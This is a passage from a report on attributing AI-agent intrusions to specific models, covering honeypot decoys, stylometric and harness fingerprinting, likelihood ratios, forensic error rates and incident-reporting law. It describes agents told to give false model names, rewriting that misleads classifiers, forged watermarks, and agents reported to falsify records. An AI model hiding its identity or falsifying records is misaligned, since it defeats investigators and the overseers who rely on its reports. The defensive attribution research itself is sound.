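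Newer models are harder to trick this way. Pasquini and colleagues used a published injection to ask attacking agents for their model's name. They got the true name in none of 30 runs, and the agents recognised the text as an injection during the attack. The researchers' own system, Shibboleth, instead makes the question part of the service, and it obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs in a direct comparison.

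One decoy appears to hold login keys for electricity substations. Agents connect to it through MCP, a standard way of linking agents to outside tools, and must state which model they run on to open a session. The decoy releases its fake keys only after the agent writes a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It rejects very short texts and exact repeats. A defender can then use both the stated model name and several samples of the model's writing as evidence.

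Agents often give more than one name for the model they run on. Across the three decoys that ask for a name, 89% of runs included the true name and 32% included a false one. The false names were mostly placeholders or models that are no longer available, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, an agent running on Grok-4.6 first called itself GPT-4o, gave its true name a few minutes later, and went on to use 69 different strings in 123 attempts to connect.

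Pasquini and colleagues therefore take the first properly formed name that isn't on a list of commonly borrowed names. This rule was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given. Rejecting the names of withdrawn models is sensible because an attacker is very unlikely to be using one, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

**Writing habits.** The second method breaks an agent's text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to strings that are rare in other texts. The averages form a long list of numbers, $f$, for each attack. The defender keeps a similar list, $T_m$, for each known model $m$, made from earlier attacks on the same decoy. After subtracting the overall average, $\mu$, from both, the software picks the model whose list points in the most similar direction:

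$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f-\mu,\; T_m-\mu)$$

Subtracting the average removes what all the models have in common, such as the vocabulary of substation maintenance. A defender can add a new model by collecting a few sample attacks, without retraining anything. But the comparison is still a closed-set test.

Shibboleth identifies the model by its stated name if there is a valid one and by its writing otherwise. On the two decoys that collect both kinds of evidence, this method picked the correct model from 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs. The result held when Pasquini and colleagues left an entire harness or type of task out of the training data. Accuracy for individual models ranged from 79% for Hy3 to 100% for Grok-4.6.

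Most of this success came from the names agents stated. Identifications based on writing alone were correct in only 36% to 54% of runs. For GLM-5.3, the stated name was correct 93% of the time, while identification from writing was correct 21% of the time. The 90% figure mainly measures how often agents state their own model's name when a service requires one, and it should carry much less weight if there is any reason to think the operator prepared for the question.

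### A separate test for the harness

The writing samples contain little information about the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy to detect it. This one appears to control software updates for a group of servers, and it takes three kinds of reading:

1. Its log contains three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide text that looks like a password before the model reads it, each by its own rules. OpenClaw hides a password inside a web address, for example, while Hermes Agent leaves that one visible and hides two other formats. The credential that an agent later tries to use, and whether part of it is missing, narrows down the harness.
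2. The decoy leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Harnesses have different default limits on how long a command may run, and they do different things when time is up.
3. The agent has reason to check several servers. Some harnesses run such checks at the same time and others run them one after another.

Each reading leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the answer is whichever harnesses appear in every set. The researchers worked out the rules beforehand from the source code of about twenty harnesses, so a reading can point to a harness that has never attacked the decoy.

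In tests on four harnesses, the method was right in 92% of runs, with 87% each for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. The method relied on firm readings in 44% of the runs and was always right in those. The other correct answers relied on weaker clues that a model could also produce by choice, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Code's figure is the least informative because Claude Code was tested only with Claude Opus 5, which was not tested in any other harness, so some of what looks like Claude Code's behaviour may be the model's.

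### When agents hide their identity

Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name whenever asked to identify themselves. The agents did so in 92% of runs. Identification accuracy fell from 95% to 8% when based on the names the agents gave, but only from 81% to 77% when based on their writing.

The researchers then changed the rule to accept a name only if the defender had writing samples from the named model, which raised overall accuracy from 8% to 79%. This worked because all three false names belonged to models without samples. The 79% doesn't measure how well the rule works when an agent falsely gives the name of a model that the defender has samples from.

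The writing result is encouraging, but it comes from one type of task, and the stored samples already covered every model, harness and task involved. The test was also probably easier than the main experiment, since the starting figure was 81%, compared with 54% for the same decoy in that experiment. It didn't include agents told to write like a different model. Yuan and colleagues found that rewriting can make classifiers attribute text to a chosen model that didn't write it, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also work on text typed into a decoy.

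The main experiment included only six attacks for each pairing of model and harness. It tested few leading proprietary models because the most capable ones refused the attack tasks. The researchers also improved the decoys by repeatedly testing them on five of the experiment's 15 models, which may somewhat inflate the results for those five. They have used the decoys on the open internet only on a small scale. One real attacker there appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The defender had no writing samples from that model, so the identification presumably rests on what the agent stated.

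### Testing an agent directly

An investigator who can give the agent instructions can prompt revealing behaviour instead of waiting for it. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool's input, including some with invisible characters. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some divisions make copying errors more likely. The tool rejected badly formed inputs with an error message, and the agent tried again.

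The first error helps identify the model's family, but it can't separate Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B because both divide text in the same way. The two models differ in how they repair the error. The smaller one often cut the string short and got stuck in repeated failures, while the larger one more often marked the troublesome character in a form the tool would accept. Zhao and colleagues estimated how often each model follows one kind of repair with another, then chose the model most likely to produce the observed sequence. This raised accuracy on the Llama pair from 50%, no better than guessing, to 93%.

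Overall accuracy was 65.2% with one string, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with fifty. Five of the six models were instructed to claim to be GPT-4o, which made little difference because the method doesn't use such claims. But all six models date from 2024 and ran in the same fixed harness. A harness that cleans up a model's output before passing it to a tool could remove many of the errors.

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 much newer models on small programming tasks. They recorded whether the agent checked its work, what it did after a temporary failure, and whether it followed the written instructions when a test contradicted them. Their method identified the model with 91% to 99% accuracy in three harnesses, using separate reference data for each. LLMmap's accuracy in the same harnesses was 45% to 57%.

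The scores were lower when some agents ran on models outside the reference data. The method identified the correct model in 71% to 76% of sessions from known models and wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of sessions from unknown models to a known one. A stricter setting reduced these wrong attributions to 2.5%, but also reduced correct identifications to 59%. An investigator would usually prefer the stricter setting because naming the wrong model can do more damage than naming none.

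### Comparing the methods

The four methods below answer somewhat different questions, so their headline accuracies don't rank them.

| Method | What the investigator observes | Candidate models | Change of harness | Models not on the list | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands (Trace) | Commands on a decoy server | 7 | The 98% result covers one fixed scenario | Closed-set test | The 98% result covers one fixed scenario |
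| Clicks and timing | Actions on a web page | 14, or 6 in the harness test | Near chance on a new harness; F1 of 0.74–0.81 after training on both | AUROC mostly above 0.60, at best 0.84 | Delays and standard instructions lowered scores until retraining |
| Shibboleth | Names and text given to a decoy | 15 | 90–92% on a new harness | A stated name can reveal one; the writing comparison always picks from its list | Names fell from 95% to 8%, writing from 81% to 77% |
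| AgentTrace | Repairs to failed tool calls | 6 | One harness only | Closed-set test | 96% with five models claiming to be GPT-4o |

Shibboleth comes closest to a real victim's situation and works best with a new harness, mainly because a stated model name doesn't depend on the harness. Only the first two rows apply to a company that had no decoy running, and they have the weakest support outside the conditions of the original experiments.

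### Why 96% accuracy is not a 96% chance of guilt

AgentTrace picked the right model out of six in 96% of test trials. Like any closed-set test, it can only pick from its list, so it would be wrong every time if the attacker used a model outside that list, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The score also depends on the number of candidate models. In one test by Lugoloobi and colleagues, F1 fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with fourteen. Leaving out plausible candidates can therefore inflate the score.

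A classifier's score for a single session can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe their scores as relative likelihoods, "rather than calibrated identity probabilities". Claude still ranks first if a session fits it badly but fits every other candidate worse. Software that rescales the scores to add up to 100% might display "Claude: 95%". Calculating a real probability also requires an estimate of how likely each model was before the test. Even identifying the model with certainty would not identify its operator.

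### What a validation study would need

None of these experiments set out to validate a method for use in a particular case. Suppose investigators want to use a hospital's server logs to show that an intruding agent ran on Claude. A suitable study would run many agents against a copy of the hospital's systems, record them with the same logging, and cut the sessions to the same length as the real one. It would include:

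- the harness used in the attack, if investigators know it, or else several likely harnesses, with at least one kept out of the training data
- models missing from the reference data, especially close relatives such as other Claude versions and models trained on Claude's output
- agents whose operators hide the model's identity, have it imitate another model or switch models during the attack
- examiners who fix the method and its threshold in advance and don't know which model produced each session

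Researchers would also need about 300 independent sessions from other models, without a single error, to show with 95% confidence that a test wrongly names Claude less than 1% of the time, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. Sessions from the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so 300 sessions from four models would be much weaker evidence than 300 sessions from fifty models. Wang and colleagues reserved only four unknown models for their final open-set test, all from families already in their reference data.

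The study should then report how often sessions from Claude produce a match at least as strong as the one in the hospital's logs, and how often sessions from other models do. It would need to update both figures whenever a developer released a model that attackers might have been using at the time.

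## Combining evidence into a level of confidence

Suppose such a study finds that 60% of Claude's sessions produce a match as strong as the hospital's, but only 2% of other models' sessions do. The match is then 30 times more probable if Claude was the source than if it wasn't. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence. The probability that Claude was responsible also depends on how likely that seemed before anyone ran the test. The rule for combining the two follows from Bayes' theorem:

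$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If investigators initially put the chance that the model was Claude at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 30 raises the odds to 30 to 9, which is about 77%. If they started at 1%, the same evidence raises the probability to about 23%.

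### A worked example

Suppose the agent that broke into the hospital also left a 600-word ransom note. Investigators run the note through a classifier that picks the right model 90% of the time from a list of 15, which is about the accuracy Pasquini and colleagues reached with their decoys. Assume the 15 models are equally likely and the classifier's errors are spread evenly among them. The classifier picks Claude, which we treat here as a single model.

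If Claude wrote the note, the chance of this result is 90%. If another listed model wrote it, the chance is 10% divided by 14, or about 0.7%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 126. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 14 gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, so the probability that Claude wrote the note is 90%.

Now allow a 40% chance that the author is a model outside the list, and assume that the classifier assigns such texts evenly among its 15 names. Over 1,500 cases like this one, the results would be:

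| True source | Cases | Cases in which the classifier picks Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60 | 54 |
| The 14 other listed models | 840 | 6 |
| Models outside the list | 600 | 40 |
| Total | 1,500 | 100 |

Claude wrote the note in only 54 of the 100 cases in which the classifier picks Claude, so the probability falls to 54%. The classifier is as good as before on the models it was trained to recognize, but "not Claude" now includes models it can never identify correctly, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 126 to about 28.

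Even 54% could be too high, because a classifier tends to confuse related models. On one of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys, GLM-5.3-Flash output the name GLM-5.3, which is another model on the list. If many of the unlisted models were trained on Claude's output, the classifier might assign 120 of their 600 notes to Claude instead of 40, and the probability would be 30%.

Studies of firearms examiners show that testing a method on a closed list can make it look much more accurate than it is. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods for the US government in 2016. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that studies in which the right gun was always among the choices had underestimated false positives and inconclusive results more than 100-fold.

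A test that can reject every candidate would help. Radvand and Duenyas (2025) propose one in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*. It tests whether a text came from a known model or an unknown source, while controlling the false positive rate. They prove that its error rates shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. But the proof assumes that the unknown source is distinguishable from the known model, and if the known model is Claude, a close relative might not be.

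Next, suppose Anthropic's detector finds Claude's watermark in the note. If the detector finds the mark in nearly all Claude texts of this length and in one in 1,000 texts from other sources, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000. Multiplying the earlier odds of 54:46 by 1,000 gives 54,000:46, which raises the probability from 54% to about 99.9%.

### When two pieces of evidence share a cause

The 99.9% figure is based on the assumption that whatever misled the classifier would not also mislead the watermark detector. That is doubtful because both tests use the same note. A model trained on Claude's answers may both write like Claude and inherit its watermark. Someone trying to frame Anthropic could imitate Claude's style and forge its watermark.

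Let $c$ be the share of the 46 wrong cases in which the same cause would also produce the watermark. The likelihood ratio of the watermark is then

$$LR = \frac{1}{c + (1-c)/1000}$$

| Share of wrong cases with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of the watermark | Probability that Claude wrote the note |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91 | 99% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 92% |
| 50% | 2 | 70% |
| 100% | 1 | 54% |

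A better watermark would hardly change this. With a common cause in 10% of the wrong cases, the ratio stays below 10 even if the chance of an accidental match is one in a trillion. DNA evidence has the same limit. In its 2016 report, PCAST points out that two people are extremely unlikely to share a full DNA profile, but a laboratory is much more likely to mix up or contaminate samples.

Both tests could also be right about the note and still mislead investigators about the break-in. The attacker might have run the agent on another model and asked Claude only to write or translate the note. Forensic scientists distinguish the source of a trace from the activity that left it. The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), gives the example of an assault suspect who has the alleged victim's DNA on his hands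 and says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a huge likelihood ratio on that question would be irrelevant, and a court could mistake it for strong support for the alleged assault.

A match between the hospital's log and Anthropic's stored tool calls would therefore add more than the watermark does, even with the same ratio of 1,000. The match concerns the break-in itself, and a model that merely writes like Claude would not produce it. The two results still aren't fully independent, because Anthropic keeps both the logs and the watermark key.

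### Why a rare match is not near-certain guilt

People often confuse the chance that an innocent source would match with the chance that a matching source is innocent, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) illustrates it with a blood type that 30% of people share. In a city of a million, 300,000 people would match blood from a crime scene, so a match does not mean that a suspect is 70% likely to be guilty. The mistake is harder to notice when the chance of a match is small. A DNA profile that one person in a million shares would still fit about 300 people in a country of 300 million.

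A developer that searches its logs faces the same problem. Suppose it searches 100 million sessions for a sequence of commands that appears in one unrelated session in a million. It should expect about 100 matches by chance. If the logs also contain the attacker's session and there is no other evidence, each matching session has about a 1% chance of being the attacker's.

Statisticians have long disagreed about how such a search affects the evidence. Stockmarr held that searching a database weakens a DNA match because it creates more opportunities for coincidence, while Balding replied that the likelihood ratio keeps its value. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) recounts this dispute and concludes that each is right under different conditions, depending on the expected number of false matches, which is the number of records multiplied by the chance of a false match.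 For the command sequence this number is 100, so the true match is hard to pick out from the coincidental ones. For a long random file name with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in an unrelated session, it is 0.0001, so a match is very strong evidence even after a search of every session.

### Where the ratios come from

Many tests don't produce a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that methods for comparing authors usually give similarity scores, and that all of them need separate calibration. Pasquini and colleagues' comparison of writing habits also gives a similarity score, which investigators would calibrate by running the comparison on texts of known origin. If 30% of Claude's texts and 1.5% of other texts scored about as high as the ransom note, the likelihood ratio would be 20.

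A classifier's likelihood ratio depends on the number of candidate models as well as on its accuracy. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a classifier that distinguished code by GPT-4.1 from code by GPT-4o more than 97% of the time. With two candidates, 97% accuracy gives a ratio of about 32, far below the 126 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time among 15 candidates. If errors were evenly spread, Pasquini and colleagues' identifications from writing alone would have a ratio of about 8 to 16, although the right model was among the first three in 54% to 78% of runs.

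ENFSI wants examiners to base these probabilities on published data where possible, and otherwise on unpublished data, simulations of the case or documented experience. They should write down what they expect to find under each hypothesis before the examination, so that the result can't shape their expectations. They should also check how much the ratio changes when they vary uncertain figures.

PCAST was much stricter about experience. It argued in its 2016 report that without a measured error rate, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has no value as evidence. For example, it cited an FBI review of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. DNA tests showed that 11% of them came from different people. Several forensic organisations replied that training, experience and professional standards could also establish that a method works. In its addendum,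 PCAST answered that only testing could do so. The Justice Department had accused PCAST of overlooking relevant studies but eventually said it had none to add.

PCAST's position seems better for AI models. A fingerprint examiner may have decades of casework experience, but nobody has comparable experience with models that developers replace every few months, and investigators seldom learn whether an earlier attribution was correct.

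Error rates remain disputed even after testing. For fingerprints, PCAST warned that false matches could be as frequent as one in 306 cases according to an FBI study, or one in 18 according to another laboratory's, as the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics* reports. The second figure came from a Miami-Dade police study that had itself reported about 3%. *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann, 2018) compares the different ways of calculating a rate from that study's data. The false match rate limits the likelihood ratio, to at most 306 with the FBI figure and 18 with the other. Kaminar, writing for a Texas prosecutors' association, objected that PCAST relied on studies that left out the second examiner who checks results in most laboratories, so errors in practice should be rarer.

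An average error rate also doesn't show whether a few sources account for most of the errors. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) estimated a false positive rate of 0.656% for bullets (95% confidence interval 0.305% to 1.42%), but 163 of the 173 examiners made no false positive errors. An AI classifier's errors may similarly come mostly from a few models, so investigators need its error rate for the most likely alternative models as well as the average.

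### Putting a ratio into words

ENFSI gives this scale as an illustration:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

In the hospital case, the classifier's result gives moderately strong support for Claude as the source over the 14 other listed models (likelihood ratio 126), but only moderate support for Claude over every other possible source (likelihood ratio 28). Because the strength of support depends on the alternative, ENFSI requires the report to state the alternative. ENFSI also warns that both hypotheses may be false.

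The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which is guidance for England and Wales, ties the precision of an expert's opinion to the quality of the data. With a large, relevant dataset, the expert reports a ratio to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. With limited data that others can inspect, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred". With experience alone, the expert gives a description in words, and nobody should turn the words back into a number. If an opinion combines several methods, the expert reports the result in the form used for the least precise one. By that rule, combining a precise watermark score with a guess about forgery should not produce a precise result.

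ISO (2025) has also published a standard, ISO 21043-4, on interpreting forensic observations. It covers both human judgement and statistical models, so its principles could apply to a model classifier.

### Comparing the types of evidence

| Evidence | Does it single out one source? | Has anyone measured its error rate? | Can someone forge it? | Who holds it? | Can an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
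| Developer's request logs | Yes, the model version and account | No | Yes, the developer can, unless outsiders hold earlier hashes | Developer | Only with access to the logs |
| Matching values in separate logs | Yes, if the value is rare | Partly, from how common the value is | Hard, but someone can plant a value | Victim and developer | Yes, if both disclose their records |
| Operator's session logs | Usually the model, sometimes the person | No | Yes, easily | Operator, or whoever obtains the machine | Yes, with a copy |
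| Watermark | The developer, seldom the version | Yes, but it varies with the key and type of text | Yes, after collecting enough samples | Developer holds the key | Seldom |
| Signed provenance record | The company whose key signed it | Accidental matches are negligible; nobody has measured misuse | Only with a stolen key or a deceived signer | Anyone with the file | Yes |
| Style of text or code | Partly, often only the model family | Yes, in experiments | Yes, by rewriting | Anyone with the text | Yes, while the models remain available |
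| Agent's actions | Partly, the model or the harness | Yes, in experiments | Yes, by changing the instructions or harness | Victim or owner of a decoy | Partly |
| Name the agent gives | Yes, if true | Yes, in experiments | Yes, with one instruction | Owner of the decoy | Seldom |
| Servers, accounts and payments | Partly, the deployer or operator | No | Yes, with stolen or rented accounts | Victim, service companies, police | Partly |

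None of these types of evidence does well on all five tests, so it makes sense to combine types that would fail for different reasons. A developer can edit its own log but not the victim's, so a match between the two logs is much stronger evidence than a second style test on the same note.

### A proposed scale

No standard scale exists for attributing incidents to AI models, so the scale below is this report's own synthesis. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, describes verbal scales as conventions that arise through consensus, and there is no consensus on this scale yet. As in US intelligence reports, the confidence level describes the basis for a judgement, and investigators should state the probability separately.

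| Claim | Low confidence | Moderate confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | A fingerprint, a stated name or a settings file alone | Session or request logs that name the model, without outside confirmation; or a watermark and a validated open-set test of the agent's actions | Logs that name the exact version and match the victim's separately kept record, with an outside check that they are complete |
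| Which developer | A fingerprint of a model family | A watermark or valid signature on material from the attack itself; or an admission without supporting records | A high-confidence model identification; or a file with the published model's hash on the attacking machine, with logs that show it in use |
| Which deployer | A name in a settings file or on a web page | A provider's account record or a valid signed request | The same, plus the deployer's own logs, contracts or payments from the time, and checks for resale and stolen keys |
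| Which operator | Language, working hours or apparent motive | Account or server records that link the instructions to one person or group | The instructions themselves, tied to that person or group by at least two separately held records, and checks for a stolen account |

Each row needs its own evidence. Investigators who can't meet even the low standard should report that they don't know.

On this scale, the evidence supports high confidence that OpenAI developed the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The two companies' records matched before they had shared them, and METR checked how complete the transcripts were. Confidence about which of OpenAI's two models took each action is only moderate, because that attribution depends on OpenAI's records. Unit 42's identification of DeepSeek's model from the hacker's session logs also deserves moderate confidence. For the espionage campaign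 that Anthropic reported in 2025, the public evidence supports moderate confidence that the model was Claude but low confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. The evidence doesn't support even low confidence about which model wrote the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

A confidence level is of little use to readers who can't see what it depends on. Each claim should therefore come with:

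- the exact question it answers, such as who wrote the note or who broke in
- the alternatives that investigators considered, including unlisted models, forgery and planted evidence
- the likelihood ratio or its rough size, the data behind it, and how far it moves under other reasonable assumptions
- every test and search they ran, including those that found nothing
- any pieces of evidence that come from the same text, machine or company
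- who held each record, what they stood to lose and what they withheld

The Forensic Science Regulator also asks experts to assess whether other experts' opinions would probably fall in a narrow, medium or broad range. For most fingerprints of AI models, the range would probably be broad at present.

Investigators should say in advance what would lower their confidence. A high rating should drop to moderate if the developer had seen the victim's records before producing its own records, or if an outsider finds a large gap in the logs. A claim that depends on a watermark or signature should drop to low if somebody stole the key before the incident. A claim that depends on style should also drop to low if a newly released model writes like the suspected model and attackers could have had early access to it. If investigators learn that an account was stolen, they should withdraw the claim about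 its operator, but they may not need to change the claim about the model.

### The case against numbers

The strongest objection to numerical scales is that nobody knows the prior odds. The 40% chance of an unlisted model in the hospital case is invented, and real investigators would have little to base such a figure on. If that chance were 10%, the classifier's result would make Claude 81% probable, but if it were 70%, Claude would be only 27% probable. Investigators could choose a figure to reach the answer they wanted.

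But investigators who avoid numbers still have to assume something about how likely an unlisted model is. Someone who writes "the style points to Claude" has assumed that it is fairly unlikely, and readers can't see or challenge that assumption. Trying several values for the chance of an unlisted model also shows when it affects the conclusion. After an independent match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability is above 99.7% whether that chance is 10% or 70%. If the match shares a cause with the classifier's result in 10% of the cases where the classifier is wrong, the probability is 98% when the chance is 10% and 79% when it is 70%. Investigators would then learn more by looking for evidence of a common cause than by arguing about the exact chance of an unlisted model.

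The Forensic Science Regulator wants expert witnesses to report how strongly the evidence supports one account over another. They can leave the prior odds and the probability of guilt to the judge or jury, who hear the rest of the case. A company that publicly names an attacker has no judge or jury to do this. It is making a claim about the final probability even if it never gives a figure, so it should explain what prior odds it assumed.

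The other objection is false precision. The 99.9% figure in the hospital case is less exact than it looks, because it depends on an even spread of errors, a guess about unlisted models and the absence of a common cause. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) is part of a debate among statisticians over whether experts should report a single likelihood ratio at all. The probability of forgery is especially hard to estimate, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer showed.

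This is a good argument against publishing one precise probability for a whole case, but a weaker one against giving numbers for its parts. A false positive rate measured on realistic cases is much more useful than the phrase "rarely wrong". Where nobody can estimate the chance of forgery, investigators can make their claim conditional, for example by saying that the note is probably Claude's unless somebody deliberately imitated both its style and its watermark. They can then describe how they looked for signs of imitation and base their confidence level on how thorough that search was.

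## What the law requires before someone is held responsible

Courts and regulators apply standards of proof rather than confidence levels. A standard of proof sets how strongly someone must establish a fact before a particular consequence follows. A developer may have to file an incident report based on a reasonable belief, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. What someone must prove also depends on the consequence, and which model acted is often not the main fact at issue.

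| Consequence | What someone has to show | Does the model's identity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | In New York, facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident happened | Yes, the developer must know that the model was its own |
| Demand for information | That the information is relevant to an inquiry within the regulator's powers | Not yet |
| Damages | In most US cases, that each part of the claim is more likely true than not | Mainly as a way to identify the company to sue |
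| Criminal conviction | The act and the mental state, beyond reasonable doubt | Less than the identity of the person or company behind it |
| State responsibility | A link between the state and whoever ran the agent, with no fixed standard | Hardly |

### Incident reports

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), this period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

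If both laws had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion and it had counted as a critical safety incident, the matching credentials and storage account on 20 July would probably have supported a reasonable belief about Hugging Face. New York's deadline would then have been 23 July and California's about 4 August. OpenAI's security alert on 19 July probably wouldn't have been enough, because it concerned OpenAI's own servers. Both time limits depend on what the developer has found out, so neither starts merely because a developer should have searched its logs and didn't.

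The reports also contain little that would help with attribution. Both laws require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't require the model version, the logs or a confidence level.

Most incidents will never reach this stage because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face intrusion against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and thereby shows materially increased catastrophic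 risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet the first two of these conditions but that the third would be hard to meet. They object that a developer often can't know whether the conditions hold before an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt.

California reached the same result. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. After the hearing, METR published its finding that some agents falsified records. The finding strengthens the case for deception but does little to show catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

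Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act gives no percentage for "reasonable likelihood", but the phrase seems to cover cases where the provider has good evidence of causation but couldn't prove it in court. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

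Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the reporting deadline depends on attribution.

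### Demands for information

A regulator needs even less evidence to start asking questions. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may demand records just to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. The demand must be within the agency's powers, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. California's courts apply a similar test to the state's attorney general, who opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general then served an investigative subpoena for details of model security. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for important records, but Mission Local reports that they got little.

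The European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents, and it can test the models itself. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

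Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company's answers to the Commission are somewhat better evidence than a blog post, because the Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers.

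Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Here it could matter exactly which model did what. OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the work at Hugging Face, but it released GPT-5.6 Sol that same month. If the exclusion covers only the prototype, the Commission would need reliable evidence of what the Sol agents did, and that evidence comes from OpenAI's records.

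### Civil claims and the EU's new product rules

A claimant in most US civil cases has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, so in principle any probability above 50% is enough. In the hospital example, the style classifier gave a 54% probability that Claude wrote the ransom note, but a court might well reject a claim that depended on that figure alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver off a Boston-area road, and the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line there. Massachusetts's highest court held that favourable mathematical odds were not enough without evidence about the particular bus. A log of the break-in is evidence of that kind. A classifier's result falls somewhere in between, because the classifier examines the actual note but relies on statistics about other texts. Some European countries require stronger proof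 for civil claims. German judges, for example, have to be convinced that a fact is true.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these facts easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A model released by that date stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

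Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI. But suppose that the agent in the hospital example had changed the settings on an infusion pump and injured a patient. A claim by the patient against the model's developer would run like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
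2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
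4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the patient needs to show only that it is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It could also argue that a model isn't defective just because a criminal found a way to misuse it.

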